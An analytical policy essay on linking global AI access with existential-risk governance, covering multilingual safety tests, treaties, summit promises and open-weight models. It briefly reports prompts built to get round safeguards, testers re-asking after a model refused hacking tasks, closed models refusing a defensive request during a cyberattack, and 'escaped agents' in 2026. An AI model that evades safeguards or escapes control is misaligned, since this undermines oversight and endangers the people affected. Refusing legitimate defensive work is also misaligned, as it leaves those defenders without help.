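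On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10–15%. Both models did worst on prompts that tried to get round their safeguards, where only about half of at least one model's answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable. In Kiswahili the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan clinic's safety could depend heavily on which model it chose.

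The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Often a model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. The institutes call their results indicative, because they ran most tests only once, had few reviewers for each language, and translated prompts instead of writing new ones for each culture.

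Singapore's government and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a public exercise in late 2024, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). People from nine countries tried to expose cultural bias in AI models in ten Asia-Pacific languages. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports a larger number of successful attempts in regional languages than in English, although this number also depends on how many people tried in each language.

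These results do not show that the gap in safeguards follows wealth. Japanese speakers were among the worst served, although Japan has its own institute and plenty of AI expertise. In the areas the Canadian evaluators tested, the models were about as likely to give an unacceptable answer in English as in Cantonese. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages. If the gap exists mainly because companies train models mostly on English, they could close it by buying better data and hiring native speakers, and no poor country would need its own institute.

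But companies have less commercial reason to hire Kiswahili speakers than Japanese ones, and they may not know which dangers to look for in Kenya. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the part of the institutes' July 2025 tests of AI agents that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. That part covered nine languages, and Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for it.

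Kenya still depended on others to run those tasks. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared the roles of ten member institutes in three joint exercises. They found no record of Kenya running a model in any of them, and the leading institutes supplied the scoring tools. In the agent test, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, so the people best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the tools. Canada, a rich country, did not run models either, so poverty cannot fully explain Kenya's role. The records do not show whether either country chose its role.

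Adan and colleagues also studied 12 projects that evaluated AI in Africa. Only two, a Ugandan project on speech recognition and a South African one on sentiment in social media posts, gave African researchers a high degree of independence. Researchers were only partly independent when they designed the tests but somebody else controlled the chips or access to models. This is partly a matter of definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. More worryingly, no benchmarking project had access to a model before its release, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release it. The argument therefore supports giving countries control over testing, not only inviting them to supply translations.

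The language gap also affects protection against the worst kinds of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, acknowledges that safety training can become less effective outside English in its guidance on testing whether models help with weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026). Attackers can exploit a model's weakness in one language to harm people who never use that language.

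### Safety rules need worldwide consent

If AI could cause a global catastrophe, what happens in every country matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assumes that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) even once. Companies can evade a rule that covers only some countries by moving to others, and governments that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to enforce it. If effective rules need nearly every country's consent, and most countries want access to AI, rules that ignore access will fail.

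The World Internet Conference report supports part of this case. It argues that national rules cannot easily constrain a technology that crosses borders, and that differences in development between countries hinder cooperation. Up to 2024, 118 countries were absent from the main AI initiatives. This shows that the world was far from general consent, but not that those countries would have evaded the rules.

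Other treaties give better evidence. Chesterman calls the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so its success came from trade pressure as well as funding.

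An excluded country can withhold its cooperation. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework that tied the sharing of influenza viruses to the sharing of vaccines. They extended the idea in the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, under which participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of that for free. But governments could not agree on the detailed terms, which they left to a later annex, and the United States, which was leaving WHO, did not join.

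Frontier AI differs from both cases because so few countries can build it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, could limit the most dangerous training without the consent of countries such as Kenya or Peru. Wide consent can also weaken a rule. Almost every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, partly because each sets its own target.

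The case for worldwide consent is stronger for misuse than for frontier training. If a criminal in one country uses an open-weight model to attack a bank in another, the police in both have to cooperate, and limits on American and Chinese training do not help them. The number of countries that matter for frontier AI could also grow as chips spread and training becomes more efficient, and the planned campus in Abu Dhabi is already outside the United States and China. Those two governments could probably start a useful agreement on frontier training, but keeping it effective for decades or extending it to misuse would require many more countries.

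### Countries can exchange restraint for access

A country gives something up when it agrees to let inspectors into its data centres or not to train a powerful model. Countries with advanced AI could offer it chips, models or money worth more than what it gives up, and everyone would be safer. Most proposals for such a bargain draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970.

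The treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members may not acquire any and must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge, with attention to the needs of developing countries. The IAEA, which is older than the treaty, also helps countries with work such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. Its statute, which Belfield quotes, requires it to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity".

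Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same two tasks. Countries could import advanced chips only if their rules for frontier AI were certified as meeting the agency's standards. The draft superintelligence treaty goes further and would deny non-members any chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.

Other researchers emphasise rewards for following safety rules. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe three things rich countries could share: resources such as computing power and data, access to finished AI systems, and money from AI profits or taxes. Any of these could depend on a country following safety rules. Work on extreme risk also discusses benefit-sharing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes it as a way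 to attract countries that are not at the frontier of AI, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it as an open research question.

Under the exchange, a state would join if B + R > C, where B is the value of the benefits it gets only by joining, R is the value it places on the reduction in risk from its own membership, and C is the cost of complying. The yearly figures below are invented.

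| State | B | R | C | B + R − C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small country with no AI industry | $3 million | about 0 | $1 million | +$2 million | Joins |
| Country building its own AI industry | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | −$3.5 billion | Stays out |
| Frontier state that pays for the benefits | −$3 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | +$7 billion | Joins |

The frontier state's R is based on the assumption that its membership cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing it $3 trillion by one percentage point. If the state thought the cut was only half a point, R would fall to $15 billion, and it would lose $8 billion a year by joining. The bargain therefore depends on the frontier states taking catastrophic risk seriously. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI overblown, so his government would presumably choose a low R.

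The country with its own AI industry would join if offered more than $4.5 billion a year, but paying two such countries would use up the frontier state's whole gain. The small country would join for $3 million. Payments in this kind of bargain depend on the danger a country could cause, not on what it lacks, so the least developed countries would get the least.

The small country's R is almost zero because the danger falls by about the same amount whether or not it signs. It has a reason to join only if non-members cannot have the benefits. Withholding benefits works for imported chips, but it would be cruel for a tool that diagnoses crop disease and impossible for an open-weight model that is already public.

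The promise also has to be credible. If the small country saw only a 30% chance of receiving its $3 million, the offer would be worth $0.9 million, less than the cost of complying. Washington's embargo on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 gave governments reason to doubt such promises. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could plan around promised benefits and be more vulnerable after losing them than if it had never relied on them. Powerful states could also threaten to withdraw the benefits to force concessions on other issues.

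The nuclear record gives mixed evidence on whether exchanges work. Belfield counts 178 of the UN's 193 member states as members of the IAEA, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. But most members had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb, and some relied on American protection, so it is hard to say how much Article IV contributed.

India's history shows two ways the bargain of access in return for restraint can fail. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main exporting countries opened civil nuclear trade to India, although it had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An important enough country may therefore get the benefits without accepting the restraint, and India or the United Arab Emirates could hope for the same with AI.

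Peaceful and dangerous uses are even harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Power stations usually run on uranium that would need much more enrichment to be used in a bomb, and inspectors can measure the difference. A general-purpose AI model may help both a doctor and an attacker, and copying its weights costs almost nothing. Belfield replies that training frontier models is a physical process that needs huge data centres and chips from a supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. He says his proposals would be much less persuasive if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

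One political difference, according to Chesterman, is that the IAEA was founded after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI has had no comparable disaster. The escaped agents of 2026 caused no harm on that scale.

In practice, governments and companies that offer AI technology rarely require safety commitments in return. In 2024, the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a deal, backed by the US government, in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The company accepted this restriction in exchange for access, but it concerned China's role as a supplier, not the safety of the models. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. As long as both powers reward loyalty, a country can get chips or models without making safety commitments.

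### Concentrated control is unfair and dangerous

A few companies and two governments control most frontier AI, so other countries earn little from it and have little say over it. The same concentration could lead to catastrophe if one badly run laboratory released a dangerous system, or if a small group used AI to take power and keep it. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. If concentrated control causes both problems, spreading control would reduce both.

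There is strong evidence that control over AI is concentrated. Chesterman writes that a small number of companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, although governments keep a good deal of power over them. Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which the leading companies attract more talent and money, which puts them further ahead. *Global Governance of AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risk, lists "power concentration and exacerbated inequality" as a risk alongside loss of control.

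The evidence that concentration could end in catastrophe is much weaker. Nobody has yet used AI to seize a state, so the case relies on reasoning about what more capable systems would allow. A government would need fewer loyal soldiers and officials if machines could do their work, which would remove a long-standing check on dictators. This is plausible, but depends on how capable AI becomes and who can resist.

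Spreading frontier AI could also replace one danger with others. Fifty countries with their own frontier laboratories would be harder to supervise than two, and any of them could make a catastrophic mistake. Dennis and colleagues explain that sharing the technology could narrow the gap between leading and lagging countries, and so tempt a lagging country to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. They add that a country expecting a share of the gains has less reason to race. Belfield thinks having few frontier companies makes regulation easier. He explores moving frontier training into a single project led by the United States and its allies, which he thinks could be safer and more legitimate than leaving it to large companies or single states.

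The best answer is that countries can share control without sharing the models. Other governments could have the right to place inspectors in the laboratories, publish what the inspectors find and vote on release, while the weights stay in a few secure buildings. An allied project like Belfield's would still leave most developing countries outside unless it gave them such powers. The argument therefore supports including countries in decisions, and perhaps giving them a share of the profits, but it does not show that every country should have the most capable models.

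### Shared causes and shared interests

Lack of access and catastrophic risk have a common cause if removing one thing would ease both. Concentrated control of AI is such a cause in principle, although only its harm to excluded countries is well documented. Testing models in too few languages is another, because testing in more languages protects Kiswahili speakers, for example, and closes safety gaps that endanger everyone else. But this explains only part of catastrophic risk, since testing in Telugu would not make a model that deceives its developers in English any safer.

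The arguments from consent and exchange show only a shared political interest, which could disappear. Rich countries would widen access because they needed other countries' signatures. If the United States and China could enforce a limit by controlling chips, they would have little reason to offer other countries anything. Developing countries can still use these arguments while their cooperation is needed, but a programme that rests on them alone would be vulnerable to a change of policy in Washington or Beijing.

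### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most prominent attempt to consider such problems in one scientific document. Its first two editions use the same three groups of risks but differ in which risks they include in them.

| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
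| Malfunctions | unreliability, bias, loss of control | unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | jobs, global divide in AI research and development, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | jobs, human autonomy |

The list fell from 13 risks in 2025 to eight in 2026. The 2025 edition had a section on the global divide in AI research and development, covering how the cost of computing power concentrates research in a few countries and makes others dependent on them. It also had a section on market concentration. The 2026 edition dropped both sections, which covered the subjects closest to the argument about concentrated control. Bengio and colleagues do not mention either subject in their footnote on what the narrower edition leaves out.

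The second edition still covers access, but as a fact about adoption instead of a risk. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The divide is now a subject for the UN Scientific Panel instead.

The clearest link between safety and access in the 2026 edition is in a foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, titled "Enabling equitable access to AI for all". He wrote that for India and the Global South, "AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness", and called for responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data. He did not explain the connection. "Institutional readiness" comes closest to the argument about testing, since a country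 needs capable institutions to find and correct failures. He also said the edition covers concentration of power, although none of its sections is devoted to that subject.

The foreword gives the Indian government's view, not the scientists' findings, because the writers alone decided the content of the chapters. Kenya's Qhala and Rwanda's Digital Umuganda were among the organisations that reviewed drafts, and researchers in Brazil and Chile were senior advisers. But none of the more than 30 writers is listed with an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Kenya had a similar role in the joint tests.

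## Arguments for keeping access and existential risk apart

The second *International AI Safety Report* covers only the risks of frontier AI, and some Swiss members of parliament want the 2027 Geneva summit to focus on extreme risks. People can care about access and still want to keep it apart from existential risk. They may think that a joint agenda weakens the rules on dangerous models, that the two problems need different tools, or that wider access sometimes makes AI more dangerous. They may also fear crowding out, where one concern takes attention, money or diplomatic time from another.

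### What became of the safety promises

The dilution argument is that a declaration covering every subject ends up binding no government. With each new subject, delegations have another paragraph to negotiate and the host has another success to announce, so a government can sign without accepting anything difficult about the original subject. The summit declarations seem to fit this argument, since the word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration and never in the New Delhi one. Deshmukh and colleagues wrote before the New Delhi summit that the original vision of a safety summit "has diluted over time", although they had disliked that vision because it covered too few dangers.

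Wording is a weak test, because a promise can still hold after diplomats stop mentioning it. Following the specific promises of 2023 and 2024 is a better test.

| Promise | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US developers must give the government their safety test results | October 2023 | Trump revoked the duty in January 2025 and asked for voluntary early access in June 2026 |
| Government institutes will test advanced models | November 2023 | Britain and the United States renamed their institutes, and both still test |
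| The institutes will work together across borders | May 2024 | They run joint tests under a new name |
| Companies will set limits on intolerable risk | May 2024 | Many have published frameworks, but each company judges itself |
| Governments will propose shared thresholds for severe risk | May 2024 | Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration contains any |

Government testing has lasted best. Britain gave its institute, AISI, an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how models began to complete expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, after managing only apprentice-level ones in 2023. Britain's AI minister says in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute works with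 developers to fix weaknesses before systems are widely used. Outsiders cannot easily check how often developers change a model as a result.

The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Brookings notes that it still convenes the international network, but its emphasis changed. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, announced in November 2023 that it would write standards for testing whether models were safe for the public. Two years later CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and reported that it was the most capable Chinese model so far but behind the leading American ones. That finding is mostly about a competitor, although hacking ability was one of the four areas CAISI tested. Danger was central again by July 2026, when the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's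 newer Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish its weights (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

The companies' promises are harder to judge. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and a few more joined later. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The promises did affect releases, since several models that year came with extra safeguards against biological misuse. But each company writes its own framework and can loosen it without anyone else's consent. American officials worried by an Anthropic release in June 2026 had to resort to export controls.

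The case of Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, shows how little they require. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking at the time of testing, and that the safeguards of the open models tested hardly hindered the institute. Z.ai may still have kept its promise, because every signatory decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

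One promise collapsed for reasons unrelated to the wider summit agenda. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and three weeks before the Paris summit. Competition with China also gave his administration a reason not to restore the requirement. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that, after Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation.

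The Seoul summit also counts against the dilution argument, because ministers there went further on both severe risks and inclusion. And one safety promise became more concrete at the Paris summit, even though its declaration barely mentioned frontier risk. The G7 had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and in Paris the OECD introduced a framework for companies to report on how they follow it. Brookings says a second version is on the way.

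The best evidence of dilution is that France dropped the thresholds. Its summit had five broad themes, and a host with one subject would have found it harder to drop them quietly. But France also wanted investment, so it might have dropped them even with a narrower agenda.

DFRLab points out that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either, so there was little binding force to lose. A broad law can still be binding. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers hiring software, facial recognition and the most capable general-purpose models, and companies that break it face fines. The Act is binding because it has a legislature and regulators behind it, which no summit has. Dropping access from the next declaration would not give anyone the power to enforce it.

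### Different tools for different problems

One argument for separation is based on who has to act, and it holds even if nothing has gone wrong. A handful of companies develop frontier AI, and governments that want to prevent a catastrophe have to test those companies' models and perhaps limit what they train or release. Almost every government has to act on access, by bringing electricity to villages, making mobile data cheaper, training staff and paying for language data.

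AISI's hacking tests show how specialised it is to test models for dangerous capabilities. In one test, "The Last Ones", a model must complete a 32-step attack unaided on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The institute ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. A full run on one of Anthropic's Opus models costs about $85, so ten cost about $850, which almost any ministry could afford. Experts who can build such a network are scarce, as are agreements with developers to test models before release, but neither helps a ministry that is trying to lower the price of mobile data.

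Work on access and work on existential risk require different amounts of money and move at different speeds, as well as requiring different skills. The £100 million that Britain first gave its AI safety institute is about 4% of the $3 billion that António Guterres wants for his global fund on access. A new model can make existing tests too easy within months, while closing sub-Saharan Africa's electricity gap could take more than a century.

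Putting one body in charge of both access and existential risk could also create a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until critics persuaded Congress to split it in 1974. An AI agency that built data centres in 50 countries and also inspected them might inspect its own projects too leniently. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines promotion and inspection, but assigns them to separate departments.

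The argument that access and existential risk need different policy tools is convincing for loss of control in a laboratory, which a country cannot prevent by improving its schools or internet connections. The argument is weaker for misuse. AISI treats the months before open models catch up with closed ones as preparation time for defenders who can use the most capable closed systems. A hospital in Malawi is unlikely to have either these systems or the defenders. Low-income countries have hardly any teams that respond to computer security incidents. Paying for more of these teams would serve both access and safety, because a country that can't repair its systems gains nothing from an early warning.

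### Openness and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Cheaper and more open AI can put dangerous capabilities in more hands. AISI explains that once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or fix weak safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but people with the weights can often undo it. AISI's testers repeated their requests when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks.

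The further open models trail the best closed ones, the more time defenders have. To measure this gap, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, averages many tests into an index of general capability and matches each open model to closed models with similar scores. AISI uses its own hacking tests. In its September 2026 report on open AI, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, calculated the delay from data on how long a task models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises the report.

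| Source | Date | Measure | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | External data on capability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |

A newer comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka gives two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

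The estimates differ more on whether the gap is growing or shrinking than on its size. AISI found that the delay in hacking, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had shrunk. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general capability had widened slightly since October 2025. Both can be right, because a model can improve faster at hacking than at other things.

The true gap may be larger than Epoch's four months. The online essay *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot train for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, the gap could be closer to eight months. The essay also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

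Kimi K3's test results support the sceptics. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports its results on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon test that uses 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged about 76%, and Kimi K3 scored far below them but above GLM-5.2. It helped with attacks without refusing. If the delay AISI measured had also applied to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed security agencies in April 2026, an open model would have matched its hacking ability between August and November. AISI warned that its results could not predict whether this would happen.

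Defenders of open models reply that closed ones entrench dependence, and the June 2026 embargo on Anthropic's models supports their argument. In Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, describes a medical model that researchers in Lausanne built with the Red Cross and are preparing to test with patients in Switzerland and Tanzania. He stresses that its makers own it and can keep it, but those makers are Swiss. If the partnership ended, a Tanzanian hospital could keep running the model but would need its own engineers to improve it.

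Open models can also help defenders. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes how Hugging Face asked leading closed models for help during a cyberattack. Their safeguards blocked the request, so the company used Z.ai's GLM instead. A bank in Nairobi might face the same refusal and have less chance of persuading an American developer to make an exception.

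The models that are hardest to control are also the least useful to poor countries. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. A clinic could run this smaller model on its own premises but would have to rent the larger one from a hosting company, though it could change hosts. A well-funded criminal group could also rent the chips needed to run the larger model.

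This leaves room for companies to compromise by publishing models that are good enough for farming, health and teaching but without unusual skill at hacking or biology. Moonshot tried something like this in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed data about hacking before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the change. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and the filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

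A ban on open models would be a cruder answer. After Kimi K3 was released, the White House hinted that it might forbid American companies to use Chinese models, and within days 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that nobody could enforce a ban on files that people can copy, so governments should prepare for powerful models without safeguards. That is probably right about models already in circulation, but less persuasive about future ones, because few companies can train them and a government can intervene before those companies publish them.

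Access and safety do conflict, but mostly over a small number of models and a few capabilities. Somebody still has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to publish. If American and Chinese officials decide alone, other countries will have trouble telling whether a limit is there for safety or to protect American and Chinese industries.

### Distraction, in both directions

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Harris spoke at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, she said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons demanded global action, and that AI was already hurting people. When a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit images,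 and about a father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted "AI safety" to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to individuals to threats to humanity.

None of Harris's cases is an existential risk as researchers use the term, because humanity's prospects would survive every one of them. Her question was about whose losses should count when governments set priorities. Harris did not claim that talk of catastrophe distracted from present harms, but others did. The essay *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which disagrees with them, quotes a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks.

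Harris's definition does not cover access. Everyone in her examples is harmed by someone's use of AI, not by a lack of access to it. She hoped that everyone would enjoy AI's benefits and promised to work with the Global South on "safety and equity". But a government could adopt her full spectrum of AI risks and protect its citizens from bad algorithms and fake images without helping a farmer who has no phone signal.

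After New Delhi, some observers complained that the focus on development had displaced discussion of AI's dangers. DFRLab criticised the declaration for lacking enforceable safety standards and wrote that the summit had avoided hard risks such as deepfakes, information warfare and the environmental cost of large models, which are far from extinction risks. DFRLab also praised India for correcting a debate it considered too narrowly focused on existential risk, so it saw both development and existential risk as possible distractions. By contrast, Ashley Casovan of the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the emphasis on global cooperation and shared tools almost felt like a return to the first summit.

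In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose convenient ones after seeing the data.

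Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third experiments, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

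Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment their readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. Participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

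One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such effect, so the drop was probably due to chance. But it had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect specific to Britain.

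Gilardi, quoted by the University of Zurich, says the public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The online essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes more broadly from the study that people who worry about one danger of AI tend to worry about others as well. The data support this for the public in two rich countries, in the minutes after reading a few headlines, but they don't show what years of coverage would do. The researchers also didn't test lack of access, since the present harms they covered all came from the use of AI.

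The bigger limit is that participants can give every danger ten out of ten, while a minister who spends an afternoon on loss of control can't spend the same afternoon on mobile data prices. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages described nearby harms such as lost jobs. That can help campaigners choose their words, but it too is little evidence about ministers or donors.

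Nobody seems to have measured how diplomats divide their time, so the evidence on whether existential risk distracts them from access is indirect. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI within eight months of the November 2023 safety summit at Bletchley, the second entirely about capacity-building. Deshmukh and colleagues think the summit's focus on future dangers set off a heated debate about existing harms, which suggests that it drew attention to those harms. Speakers still raised access when catastrophic risk returned to UN debate in September 2026, though the Security Council held no separate meeting on access.

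Crowding out is more plausible for small delegations. In 2027 the UN Global Dialogue in New York and the AI summit in Geneva will be seven weeks apart. A foreign ministry with one official for technology may have to choose between them. Separate meetings on access and catastrophe would leave that official with even less time.

Funding is easier to trace, though only through pledges. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination, more than Britain's first budget for its AI Safety Institute. Britain and its partners also promised £80 million for AI in Africa, and the Gates Foundation's $1 billion plan is larger than all of these sums combined. There is no sign in these figures that safety testing has taken money from access, though a particular donor could have moved funds from one to the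 other.

Access programmes may lose more money to other spending than to AI safety. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. That cut affects access far more than the government's spending on testing AI models.

### Separate bodies that report to each other

Testing and infrastructure need different staff, which favours separate bodies. But decisions about open models affect both safety and access, so the two bodies would need to consider each other's work. One compromise is to keep them separate and require them to share what they learn.

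The separate bodies already exist, but the main link between them is Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. That link would end if he left either job. DFRLab warned after New Delhi that the initiatives could develop in isolation.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a working model. Its members set the limits together, while an executive committee of seven richer and seven developing countries manages its fund for developing countries and reports to the yearly meeting of all members. The money and the limits are managed separately, but the same governments oversee both. AI has no treaty above its separate bodies, so the duty to report would have to come from a UN resolution or an agreement among the institutes.

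Speed would be harder to arrange. Suppose the institutes found in June 2027 that a new closed model could break into a widely used hospital records system. If open models still trailed by four to seven months, a comparable model might become available for anyone to download between October 2027 and January 2028. The Dialogue would have met a month before the discovery and would not meet again until 2028, if member states renew it. The institutes would need a way to warn governments within days, and enough trust to do so without publishing instructions for the attack.

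Somebody also has to receive the warning and act on it, so donors would have to pay for security teams in countries that have none. Information would also have to flow the other way. A health ministry that finds a model giving dangerous advice in Kiswahili should be able to report it to people who can test the model and press the developer to correct it. Kenya, which belongs to the institutes' network, could try this early.

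Each body would also need a subject that its hosts could not drop, or the exchange would end as soon as priorities changed. The Dialogue's fixed themes keep access on its agenda, but the summits have nothing comparable for severe risks.

American opposition is the largest political obstacle to linking access and existential risk. The United States opposed the UN Scientific Panel, so it is unlikely to accept a duty to report to the UN. However, its institute convenes the international network and has continued testing models with the British. A link would have a better chance if it began with technical warnings from the network to national security teams rather than with a UN negotiation in New York. It would reach more people if India, which had no institute in the network, joined.
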